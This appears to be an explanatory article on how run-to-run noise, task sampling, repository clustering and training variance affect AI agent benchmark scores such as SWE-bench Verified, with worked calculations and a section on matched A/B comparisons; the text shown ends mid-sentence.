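# Small score differences between AI agents: replays, matched A/B tests and estimates drawn from separate runs

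## What one run of an agent benchmark measures

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. A program passes the model's output to a command line or file editor, returns the result, and repeats this until the model submits its work. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically checked tasks. In each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the agent receives a problem report from a public software project and has to change the code. Automated tests then check whether the change works. The score is the percentage of tasks solved. Papers and leaderboards often present a difference of a few percentage points as progress.

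The percentage varies from run to run even when nobody has changed anything. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, ten times over the 500 tasks with the same agent program and settings. The worst run solved 107 tasks (21.4%) and the best 132 (26.4%). If a rival agent scored 23.4% in a single run, a developer would conclude that the rival was two points better after seeing only the worst run, or three points worse after seeing only the best.

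### Terms, with the numbers of that example

An attempt is one try by an agent at one task, and the benchmark normally records it as solved or not solved. A run is one pass over the whole task set, so a run on SWE-bench Verified contains 500 attempts and gives one score. Some papers call a single attempt a run. A replay repeats an attempt or run with the same configuration, starting from a clean state. The solve rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and a point is one percentage point of solve rate.

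An arm is one configuration in a comparison, made up of the model, the agent program, the prompts, the tools and the limits. Any of these can change the score, so a score reported with only the model's name is incomplete. For example, Devstral-2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, solved 63.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks through one agent program and 34.9% through another.

The standard deviation describes how far a single run typically falls from the average of many runs. For the Qwen3-32B arm above, the average is 23.9% and the standard deviation is 1.4 points. If run scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of runs fall within 1.4 points of the average and about 95% within 2.8. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this assumption on all twelve of their arms, and eleven passed, though with ten runs per arm the test could have detected only large departures. The difference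 between two single runs varies more than either score, because both scores vary. Its standard deviation is 1.4 × √2, or about 2.0 points. Two runs of this unchanged agent will therefore differ by two points or more roughly three times in ten, so chance alone can easily produce a lead like the rival's in the example.

The standard error measures the uncertainty of an average. With independent runs, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 1.4 / √10 = 0.44 points. More replays shrink the standard error but not the standard deviation, which is a property of the arm and the task set. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of experiments. For ten runs, it extends 2.26 standard errors on either side of the average, so the true average of this arm on these 500 tasks plausibly lies between 22.9%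 and 24.9%.

Power is the probability that a planned test detects a true gain of a stated size. A test with low power usually detects no difference even when one exists, so "no difference detected" is very weak evidence that two arms are equal. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a two-point gain with 80% power takes about nine runs per arm, but most published comparisons have one.

### Where the variation comes from

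A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software draws one at random. This randomness is deliberate, and a setting called temperature controls it. Higher temperatures give unlikely tokens a better chance, while at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

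Setting the temperature to 0 usually doesn't make a model repeatable in practice, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI hardware, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 again gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. A model performs very large numbers of such additions for every token, and their order depends on how the software divides up the work.

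Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation in a model's answers to server load. A server processes requests from many users in batches, the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and the batch size alters the order of the sums. Most of the resulting differences are harmless, but when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a change in the last digit can reverse their ranking. In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quotes, the lab rejects the popular explanation that the variation comes from processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order, because the standard calculation usually contains no step where that order matters. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that the number and version of the graphics processors also changed a model's answers.

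Engineers can remove this source of variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of SGLang, an open-source serving system, that fixes the order of the sums whatever the batch size. The mode slows generation by about 34% on average. It also accepts a seed, so that even random draws repeat exactly. Evaluators who rent a model through someone else's service generally can't turn on such a mode. Even a repeatable score is only one sample of the scores the agent could get. A one-word edit to the prompt would presumably resolve all the near-ties anew, so an edit that doesn't improve the agent could still move a deterministic score by a point or two.

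Agents have a source of noise that plain question-answering lacks, because they work inside a live computer. Commands take longer on a busy machine, downloads fail, and a test suite can hit a time limit one day but not the next. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found a 6-point difference between the most generous and the most restrictive resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. This is a difference between two arms, since the limits are part of the arm, but it becomes run-to-run noise when resources vary from hour to hour and nobody records it. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench responded in version 4.0 by running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that don't affect the scores. They report fewer timeouts than in version 3.0 and, as a result, less noise.

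The last step of a run is grading. When automated tests decide the result, the verdict on a given piece of work can be very stable. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, graded coding tasks with a known correct fix and with no fix at all. For 1,016 combinations of task and control, the grading was repeated on a different machine or version of the grading software, and no verdict changed. Verdicts on an agent's partly correct patches might well be less stable. A stable grader can also make the same mistake every time, and no number of replays will expose it. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts review agents' work on several benchmarks of tool use. In one task, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader looked for the string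 "1628", a total that still included the cancelled flights.

Other benchmarks use a second language model as the judge, and then the grader has sampling noise of its own.

### How one token becomes a different solution

A single swapped token can change the rest of an agent's run, because a language model computes each new token from all the text before it, and for an agent that text includes the results of its own commands. A different word can lead to a different command, which returns different output, and everything after that builds on that output.

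Bjarnason and colleagues trace two attempts by Qwen3-32B, run at temperature 0, to make a small addition to a class called Paginator in the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens of the two attempts were identical. At token 94, one attempt continued with a plan to search for the Paginator class, and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. The two plans mean nearly the same thing, but the first attempt then searched inside one file that it assumed was the right one, while the second searched the whole directory and found more of the surrounding code. The first attempt inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax, but the second solved the task.

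Such splits come early in an attempt. With DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B that its developers trained further for coding, the median pair of attempts first differed at token 5 under the recommended temperature of 1.0 and at token 56 under temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B itself, the medians were token 9 and token 32. Attempts run to thousands of tokens, so all four positions fall within the first few percent.

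The first differing token is often a harmless choice of words, and many attempts that take different routes end in the same verdict. A later split also did not make DeepSWE-preview's score steadier. On the agent program where the split moved from token 5 to token 56, the standard deviation was 1.0 points at both temperatures. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the noise, which is plausible, but they did not compare short tasks with long ones.

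### Sixty thousand attempts on SWE-bench Verified

The Django case comes from the most thorough published measurement of run-to-run noise in coding agents. Bjarnason and colleagues combined three models with two agent programs: nano-agent, a minimal one they wrote, and R2E-Gym, a richer one that DeepSWE-preview's developers had used in training. They tested each of the six combinations at the temperature the model's makers suggest and at temperature 0, which gave twelve configurations. They ran each configuration ten times, with 500 attempts per run, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Two of the models ran on the group's own servers and Devstral-2 ran on Mistral's hosted service, so a fault in one piece of software is unlikely to explain the results.

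| Model and agent program | Suggested temperature: mean solve rate, % (standard deviation, points) | Temperature 0: mean solve rate, % (standard deviation, points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 (0.7) | 16.4 (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 (1.4) | 22.3 (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 (1.0) | 20.4 (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 (1.5) | 19.2 (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 (1.1) | 63.8 (1.6) |
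| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 (1.5) | 35.4 (1.7) |

Across ten runs of each configuration, the gap between the best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The largest gap was for Devstral-2 on nano-agent at temperature 0, which scored between 60.6% and 66.6%. This gap tends to grow with the number of runs. For ten draws from a normal distribution, it averages about three standard deviations, and two runs picked at random will seldom differ by that much. The standard deviation is therefore a better measure of how much scores vary between runs. Its median across the twelve configurations is about 1.5 points.

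At temperature 0, the standard deviations range from 1.0 to 1.8 points, and in all six pairs they are at least as large as at the higher temperature. These results don't establish that greedy decoding makes agents noisier, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. An estimate of 1.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.7.

Setting the temperature to 0 also lowered the score of DeepSWE-preview running on nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%, a drop too large to be run-to-run noise. Devstral-2's score on the same program changed by 0.3 points, well within the noise. An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 to get a cleaner comparison may make the agent worse without reducing the noise.

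*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result using a different method. The team repeated every configuration 30 times on six tasks ranging from arithmetic puzzles to sonnets, mostly without the tool use that defines an agent. Scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more. Better prompts and more forgiving answer-parsing raised the average score but did not change the spread. A better evaluator was one of the few changes that narrowed it. On a number puzzle where a program can check every intermediate step, the search procedures became more accurate and more consistent when the correct verdict replaced the model's own guesses about its progress.

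It is less clear how far the SWE-bench figures apply to other agents. All three models have open weights, and their solve rates lie between 16% and 64%. An agent's score has less room to vary if it solves nearly every task or almost none. Neither agent program shortens or summarises its history when it grows long, though many commercial products do, and Bjarnason and colleagues leave the effect of that to future work. For a mid-range coding agent, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks is a sensible starting assumption until replays of that agent exist.

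### When the grader varies too

LiveMCPBench tests agents on tasks that require external software tools and uses a language model to judge the results. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one configuration 23 times on its 95 tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

That is more than three times the typical figure for SWE-bench Verified. Part of the difference comes from the size of the benchmark. Other things being equal, the standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 3.4 on 95. The grading procedure is the most likely cause of the rest. In every run, the default scorer has a language model write a new list of key points that a good solution to each task must meet, then has a model judge the agent's work against that list. The same work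 can therefore get a lenient list in one run and a strict one in another, and the judge's decisions on borderline cases can also vary.

If all 95 attempts were independent and each had the same 69.4% chance of success, the standard deviation of the scores would be 4.7 points. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which can only lower that figure. The observed standard deviation was slightly higher, at 5.4 points. With 23 runs, the excess could be luck, or something may have affected many tasks at once in some runs, such as an outage of a shared tool. These data don't show how much of the spread comes from the judge, because the agent also made new attempts in each run. Separating the two would require saving one set of the agent's attempts and grading it repeatedly.

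### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Benchmarks that allow repeated attempts report more than one kind of score. The usual solve rate goes by the name pass@1: the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. To estimate them, an evaluator makes m attempts at each task and counts the successes, c. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimates for one task are

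pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose two agents each attempt three tasks four times. Agent A solves one task in all four attempts, another in two, and the third in none. Its pass@1 is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 50%. The four attempts at the second task form six possible pairs. Five pairs contain at least one success, so pass@2 is (1 + 5/6 + 0) / 3 = 61%. One pair contains two successes, so pass^2 is (1 + 1/6 + 0) / 3 = 39%. Agent B solves every task in two of four attempts. Its pass@1 is also 50%, but its pass@2 is 83% and its pass^2 is only 17%. B is the better choice for someone who can recognise a good answer and discard the others, while A is better for someone who needs the same task done correctly every day.

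Scores of different kinds shouldn't be ranked together, because the gaps between them are much larger than the gains under discussion. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym has a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If its pass@5 were compared with another agent's pass@1 of 45%, DeepSWE-preview would appear to lead by about eight points, even though its own pass@1 is lower. pass@k also relies on a way to identify the successful attempt, which the benchmark does with hidden tests that a user of the agent won't have.

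A milder version of the problem arises within pass@1. Epoch AI notes that scores on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard are generally averages over several runs. Many papers also report pass@1, but from a single run. Both estimate the same quantity, but an average of five runs has less than half the standard error of a single run.

### A competition with one score a day

Bjarnason and colleagues measured noise in agents that nobody was trying to improve. Nguyen's record shows how such noise affects a team during development. The record comes from the Gemma 4 Developer Agent competition, in which entrants build coding agents around Gemma 4, Google's family of open-weight models. Each entry is a set of configuration files that specify the agent's prompts, tools, sampling settings and limits. The organisers load these files into their own system, serve the model on four GPUs, and run the agent on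 hidden SWE-bench-style tasks, one at a time, within 12 hours.

The public leaderboard gives the share solved on 58 of the hidden tasks, and a team may submit once a day. Each task is worth 1.7 points, so a single score can't show a one-point gain. Outside analyses that Nguyen cites put the standard deviation of a single hosted score at about 1.5 tasks. Teams therefore have to develop their agents elsewhere. Nguyen's workstation completed about 250 attempts an hour on public tasks, which made real comparisons practical.

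The released record has 9,660 rows, nearly all of which give a single attempt and its outcome. Most come from E4B, a small Gemma 4 model that solves about one task in five, and 710 come from the larger, slower 31B model. The time limit cut off 12.6% of the 31B model's attempts on the competition's development tasks, compared with 0.3% of E4B's attempts on the workstation. On a slower machine, the 31B model would therefore solve fewer tasks, while E4B's score would barely change.

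The main reason to use the record is that few teams publish their failed ideas in this much detail, but it has serious limits as evidence. It is a preprint with one author, and AI agents did most of the work: they built the agents under test, ran the experiments, and wrote the analysis scripts and the paper's text. Other AI agents checked the results, while a human owner approved machine time and releases. Where the paper calls something "verified", it means that those agents checked it and no human reviewed it.

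Nguyen fixed the rules for the main experiments before seeing any outcomes. Many other analyses came afterwards, including the estimates of run-to-run noise and all comparisons between experiments, and the paper labels them as such. The noise estimates also rest on a single baseline agent. The 31B model attempted each development task only once, so there is no way to tell a better configuration from a luckier run. A few result files went missing.

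Outsiders can use the released rows to recount the solved attempts and recompute the statistics, but they can't rebuild the E4B agents. This is because Nguyen withheld the prompts and configuration files while the competition was running, and planned to release the baseline's files in December 2026. The counts are therefore more reliable than any explanation of why one agent did better than another.

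## Two questions: the same tasks again, or new tasks

Replays measure how much an agent's score varies on one fixed set of tasks, but not how much it would vary on a different set. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example in which two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions. Model A gets 50 right, model B gets 52, and neither ever changes an answer, so B leads by two points in every replay. On 100 new questions of the same kind, though, either score could easily move by five points, and A might score higher.

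People therefore use one score to support the claims that the arm would score about the same on these tasks again and on other tasks like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presents a statistical framework for such claims. *New Report*, NIST's summary of that work, uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the benchmark's own questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

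The first claim is sometimes enough, as when a developer only wants to know whether an edit changed the agent's behaviour at all. Wang gives the example of driving tests whose full list of questions is public. Someone choosing an agent to work on their own code needs the second claim, and so does nearly everyone who announces that one agent is better than another.

### The variance of a score

Let p be the chance that an arm solves a particular task in one attempt. The attempt counts as 1 or 0, so its variance is p(1 − p). This is zero when the arm always or never solves the task, and largest when p is one half. Averaging R independent attempts at the task divides the variance by R. The score averages over N tasks, which divides it by N as well. Writing W for the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, we get

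variance on the same tasks = W / (N × R)

Now suppose that the N tasks are a random sample from a large pool. The sample may happen to contain more easy tasks than the pool does. If B is the variance of p from task to task, this luck adds B/N:

variance on new tasks = B / N + W / (N × R)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this split for language-model benchmarks from the law of total variance, a standard result in statistics. R appears only in the second term, so replays can shrink that term towards zero but don't change the first. Adding more tasks shrinks both terms.

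When R is 1, the sum reduces to the binomial formula. Let μ be the average of p. Then W equals μ minus the average of p², and B equals the average of p² minus μ², so they add up to μ − μ², or μ(1 − μ). Dividing by N gives the textbook variance for N coin flips with the same probability of success. For a single run, the binomial formula thus measures the noise on new tasks, but it overstates the noise on the same tasks unless every task is equally hard.

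### One hundred tasks

Take a benchmark of 100 tasks and an agent that never solves 60 of them, always solves 10, and solves each of the other 30 half the time. Its average score is 25%. Only the 30 uncertain tasks produce run-to-run noise:

W = 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, and √(0.075 / 100) = 2.7 points

The task-sampling uncertainty comes from the differences in difficulty:

B = 0.10 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.25 − 0.25² = 0.1125, and √(0.1125 / 100) = 3.4 points

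Variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(2.7² + 3.4²) = 4.3 points. The binomial formula, √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100), gives the same figure.

| Attempts per task | Run-to-run noise, points | Task-sampling uncertainty, points | Both together, points | Binomial formula on all attempts, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

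Attempting each task four times halves the run-to-run noise, but the total noise falls only from 4.3 to 3.6 points. Adding a second set of 100 tasks, with one attempt at each task, would reduce it to 3.1 points with half as many attempts, although new tasks usually cost more than replays.

The last column shows a common mistake. With four attempts per task, an evaluator has 400 results and may put them all into the binomial formula, which gives 2.2 points. That is too large for the same tasks, where the noise is 1.4 points, because the formula counts lasting differences between tasks as luck. For new tasks, where the uncertainty is 3.6 points, it is too small, because a fourth attempt at one task adds very little information about other tasks.

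A single run can't separate the two kinds of noise. An agent that solves 25 of 100 tasks may solve the same 25 every time, with no run-to-run noise, or have a 25% chance on every task, in which case all 4.3 points are run-to-run noise. Two attempts per task are enough for a first estimate. For a task solved in c of R attempts, the evaluator calculates (c/R)(1 − c/R), multiplies by R/(R − 1) to correct a bias, and averages over tasks to get W. Subtracting W/R from the variance of the task averages gives B.

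This method also measures run-to-run noise far more precisely than the usual one, which takes the standard deviation of a few run scores. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions, five runs and a 50% chance of success on each question, the variance of the usual estimate was about 500 times larger. A team can therefore learn much more from five runs if it saves every attempt's result instead of only the totals. The method assumes that attempts fail independently. If an outage spoils dozens of tasks in one run, the extra noise will show up in the run totals but will mostly not appear in the task-by-task estimate.

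### The ceiling on repetition

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both terms for 16 language models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. Each model wrote five solutions to each problem under each of two prompts, and LeetCode's own judge accepted or rejected each of the 15,840 solutions.

The most that replays can achieve is to remove W completely. The variance with one attempt per problem, divided by the variance with unlimited attempts, is therefore a ceiling on what repetition can buy:

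ceiling = (B + W) / B = 1 + W / B

For the 100-task agent above, the ceiling is 1.67. Zhou and colleagues found a median ceiling of 1.34 and a range from 1.05 to 1.71, excluding two models whose settings were inconsistent or outside the researchers' control. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that gained most. Repetition helps so little because few problems have uncertain outcomes. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 80% of the problems.

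Zhou and colleagues also checked the pooled binomial interval, which treats a model's 495 attempts under one prompt as independent. The correct interval was about twice as wide as the pooled one for new problems, and about half as wide for the same problems again. When they resampled the problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate at the 95% level.

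The low ceiling may not apply to agents. These models wrote one short program per attempt, at a temperature of 0.3, and Zhou and colleagues warn that higher temperatures or more problems of medium difficulty would raise the ceiling. The agents in the previous section look more variable. DeepSWE-preview had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so all five attempts had the same outcome on about 63% of SWE-bench tasks. For Qwen3-32B on the same agent program, the run-to-run standard deviation was 1.4 points, while the binomial formula gives 1.9. Run-to-run noise would then make up about half of the variance, which puts the ceiling near 2. This estimate is rough because the standard deviation comes from only ten runs, and the share could be anywhere from a quarter to nearly all.

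### The Gemma baseline, run again

Nguyen ran an unchanged E4B agent on the same 128 tasks in two sessions, with four attempts per task in each session. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in the first session and 97 in the second, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. It failed all eight attempts on 83 tasks and succeeded in all eight on 10, so all the variation came from the other 35 tasks.

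Nguyen estimates from the variation within tasks that one session's score has a standard deviation of 1.01 points, while the binomial formula for 512 attempts gives 1.75. The choice between them matters when a developer reruns an agent to check that nothing has changed. A three-point difference between the two sessions would have been 1.2 times the standard deviation of such a difference under the binomial formula, and easy to dismiss. The task-level estimate would have made it 2.1 times, which is a reason to look for a cause.

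The same 1.75 points understates the uncertainty of a claim about new tasks. Run-to-run noise makes up only about a third of the binomial variance, so the rest must come from differences between tasks. With 128 tasks, those differences contribute about 2.8 points of uncertainty, and the total is 3.0 points. Repeating the runs can reduce the variance by a factor of at most about 1.5, which is within the range that Zhou and colleagues found.

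"Never solved" here means unsolved in eight attempts. A task that the agent solves one time in ten would stay unsolved through eight attempts 43% of the time. Nguyen also ran a modified agent alongside the baseline in each session. The two modified agents together solved seven of the 83 tasks at least once, in 10 of 664 attempts, and such rare successes may occur without any improvement in the agent. The two sessions are consistent with the estimated noise, but one pair of sessions is a weak test of that estimate. A stronger agent could also have a larger share of uncertain tasks.

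### Which noise is larger

Zhou and colleagues find that the choice of problems matters more than run-to-run noise, while Wang, using more than 100,000 pairs of models, finds that run-to-run noise is typically larger. Zhou and colleagues split the variance of one model's score, but Wang splits the variance of the difference between two models on the same questions, where much of the shared difficulty cancels, as the next section explains. The disagreement is smaller for single scores, where the distribution that Wang fits to question difficulties implies that the two sources of noise contribute equally, giving a ceiling of 2.

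Temperature explains some of the remaining gap. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that run-to-run noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and task-sampling uncertainty was larger at 0.2. The total was about the same at both temperatures.

Miller shows how this can happen. Suppose a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. At temperature 0 it would always choose its more likely answer, so it would always get the first question right and the second wrong. The noise within each question disappears, but the questions now differ more from one another. If the same happened to the 100-task agent's 30 uncertain tasks, with half always solved and half never solved, its average would stay at 25% and its total uncertainty at 4.3 points. All of that would now be task-sampling uncertainty, which replays can't reduce. Miller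 therefore advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. The case for lowering it is even weaker for real agents, since the SWE-bench measurements in the previous section found no drop in run-to-run noise at temperature 0.

NIST's summary compares two sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests, and does not identify either source of noise as generally dominant. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both sets. The models were more consistent when they repeated a question about a small table of data than when they repeated one about whether an argument is logically valid, but their performance varied more from question to question on the table problems. Replays can therefore help much more on one benchmark than on another with the same average score, so an evaluator has to measure how much noise comes from each source for the arm and tasks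 at hand.

To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, a kind of regression that estimates an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each question. In their analysis of 22 AI models, this method gave narrower intervals than simple averaging did, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

Published error bars often cover only one kind of noise. Wang calls the confidence intervals in the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench incorrect because they reflect only run-to-run noise. They do measure how much a score would vary if an agent repeated the same tasks. But they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which is probably large because the benchmark had fewer than 100 tasks at the time.

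### Tasks from the same repository

The formula for new tasks assumes that each task is drawn independently from the pool. But coding benchmarks usually take many tasks from a few software repositories, and an agent that handles one repository's code well tends to solve several of its tasks. Tasks from the same repository therefore form a cluster, which provides less information than the same number of unrelated tasks.

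Clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, allow for this. Miller's version starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for tasks in the same cluster:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/N²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all ordered pairs of different tasks i and j in the same cluster

Here sᵢ is the score on task i, averaged over its attempts, and s̄ is the benchmark score. If both tasks in a pair score above s̄, or both score below it, the product of their differences from s̄ is positive and the standard error grows. If tasks in a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

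The correction can be large. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each translated into several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

The Gemma agent's solve rate also varied widely between repositories, from 7% to 34% among those with at least ten tasks. In a separate experiment on 231 tasks from 15 repositories, with four attempts per task, it succeeded in 220 of 924 attempts, or 23.8%. Nguyen reports the interval clustered by repository, and the published counts are enough to calculate the other three intervals.

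| Intended claim or method | 95% interval for the solve rate, % |
|---|---|
| The same tasks again | 22.1 to 25.5 |
| Pooled binomial, treating all 924 attempts as independent | 21.1 to 26.6 |
| New tasks, treating the 231 tasks as independent | 19.1 to 28.5 |
| New tasks from other repositories, with 15 clusters | 16.7 to 30.9 |

The widest interval is about four times the width of the narrowest. An agent's gain can therefore be detectable on the same tasks but not in a test across repositories, as happened with one of Nguyen's modified agents. Wang's analysis leaves out clustering, so it may underestimate task-sampling uncertainty on benchmarks like these.

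The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from SWE-bench, which draws on 12 Python repositories. For a claim about code in other repositories, the sample size is closer to 12 than to 500.

Even a clustered interval applies only to repositories that resemble the sampled ones. The Gemma baseline solved about 20% of its attempts on the workstation, but its score on the hidden tasks was 6% on the competition's public leaderboard. Sampling error of the size in the table doesn't explain the gap. The hidden tasks may be of a different kind, but Nguyen did not test the possible reasons.

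### Intervals for small benchmarks

Most confidence intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. An evaluator can then use the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% interval. The approximation becomes inaccurate when there are few tasks or the score is near 0% or 100%. An agent that solves none of 24 tasks gets a standard error of zero, so its interval contains only 0%, even though it might solve other tasks of the same kind.

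The Wilson interval avoids this by covering the true solve rates that are compatible with the observed count. For 0 of 24 tasks solved, it runs from 0% to 14%. An early Gemma test solved 4 of 24, for which Nguyen gives a Wilson interval of 7% to 36%, while the bell-curve method gives 2% to 32%.

*Don't use the CLT in LLM evals with fewer than a few hundred datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), which Zhou and colleagues cite, advises against bell-curve intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), for small benchmarks. Miller uses them for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, where the choice of method makes little difference at a moderate score. If a model solves 137 of the 164, a bell-curve interval and one that avoids the CLT differ by less than a percentage point at either end. The choice matters much more for a benchmark with only 20 or 30 tasks, or one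 whose tasks agents almost never solve.

Replays don't add tasks to a benchmark. An evaluator who makes ten attempts at each of 24 tasks still has 24 tasks, and a Wilson interval for 240 attempts would repeat the pooling mistake. When tasks are grouped into clusters, such as repositories, the number of clusters has to be large. The Gemma experiment had 231 tasks but only 15 repositories, few enough for standard clustered tests to give misleading error rates. Nguyen therefore simulated how often the tests would give false alarms before using them.

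### When the claim is about a training method

So far the model has been fixed, but a claim that a training method produces better agents is about models that nobody has trained yet. Training also involves chance, in the order of the examples, the starting values of new parameters and the selection of training data. Replaying one trained model, on old tasks or new ones, can't show how the next one would turn out. If T is the variance from one training run to the next and M is the number of trained models, the uncertainty includes a further term, T/M, which can be reduced only by training more models.

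Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, show how large this term can be. They took a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites through screenshots and trained it to correct particular mistakes. In one case, the model proceeded as if it had already switched on a search filter when it hadn't, and the training was meant to make it click the filter's button. An earlier draft of the paper reported 0 out of 14 across four attempts to train this repair, and concluded that training couldn't fix the problem. Five repetitions of the training then gave success rates of 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% on screens from new sessions.

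To find the source of the variation, Sahu and Pandey collected three separate batches of training data and trained eight models on each, using a different random seed for each model. They did this for three kinds of mistake. Retesting a finished model gave the same result, so evaluation noise was practically zero, and retesting could not have revealed the variation between models. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. For the filter mistake, the hardest of the three, the choice of training data accounted for 48%, and neither data nor seed explained much of the rest.

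They then applied the variance from their hardest case to a published gain of 7.7 points on a phone-operating benchmark. If training varied that much there, a comparison based on one training run per method would favor the worse method 33% to 44% of the time. This estimate is hypothetical, and the variance behind it comes mainly from one model and a few dozen test screens. It is also the variance in how often the model took the right action on a critical screen, which may vary more than its success rate on whole tasks. Training may well vary less elsewhere, but a single training run can't show whether it does.

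Wang gives a milder example by comparing models that differ only in their training seed. If seeds made no difference, about 5% of the pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. More than 5% did on one question-answering test, and fewer did on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. A significant difference between two such models can be real, meaning that one would also do better on new questions, but it isn't evidence for a training method, because both models were trained with the same one.

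## Matched A/B comparisons

A developer who changes an agent mainly wants to know how much the new version's score differs from the old one's. This difference can be much more certain than either score. A matched A/B comparison runs the two versions, called arms, on the same tasks, in the same session and under the same conditions. It then analyses the difference on each task, so anything that affects both arms equally cancels out.

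### What the arms should share

| Shared by both arms | Error that sharing removes |
|---|---|
| Tasks | One arm gets an easier set of tasks |
| Session | Server load, network access or software versions change between the arms |
| Machine | One arm runs on faster hardware or has more memory |
| Time limits and other limits | One arm gets more time, tokens or tool calls per task |
| Grader | One arm gets more lenient grading |
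| Random draws | One arm is luckier in its token choices or tool failures (sharing removes only part of this) |

If the developer is testing a new time limit, only that limit should differ between the arms. If a language model writes new grading criteria in every run, as in LiveMCPBench, the evaluator can save one list of criteria per task and apply it to both arms.

In Nguyen's early experiments with the 31B Gemma model, one arm, in which a root agent handed each task to a separate coder agent, solved 20 of 30 tasks. Another arm, with the same coder but a different root agent, solved 16 of the same tasks in a later session, when the machine's load was different. Because the arms ran in different sessions, Nguyen could not tell whether the new root agent or the session caused the drop. With one attempt per task, it could also have been luck.

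The order within a session also matters. Suppose a server gradually slows down, which lowers either arm's score by 0 points in the first hour, 1 in the second, 2 in the third and 3 in the fourth. If arm A runs for the first two hours and arm B for the next two, A loses 0.5 points on average and B loses 2.5, which shifts the difference by two points in A's favor. In the order A, B, B, A, both lose 1.5 points on average and the difference is unaffected. Giving each arm early and late positions equally often is called counterbalancing. Evaluators usually alternate much faster, task by task. Statisticians call a session in which the arms alternate under shared conditions a block.

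If the arms alternate on a shared model server, one that generates a lot of text can slow the other down. This hardly matters for an agent that finishes well within its time limit, but it could make a slower agent run out of time on some tasks.

### The variance of a difference

For any two scores A and B,

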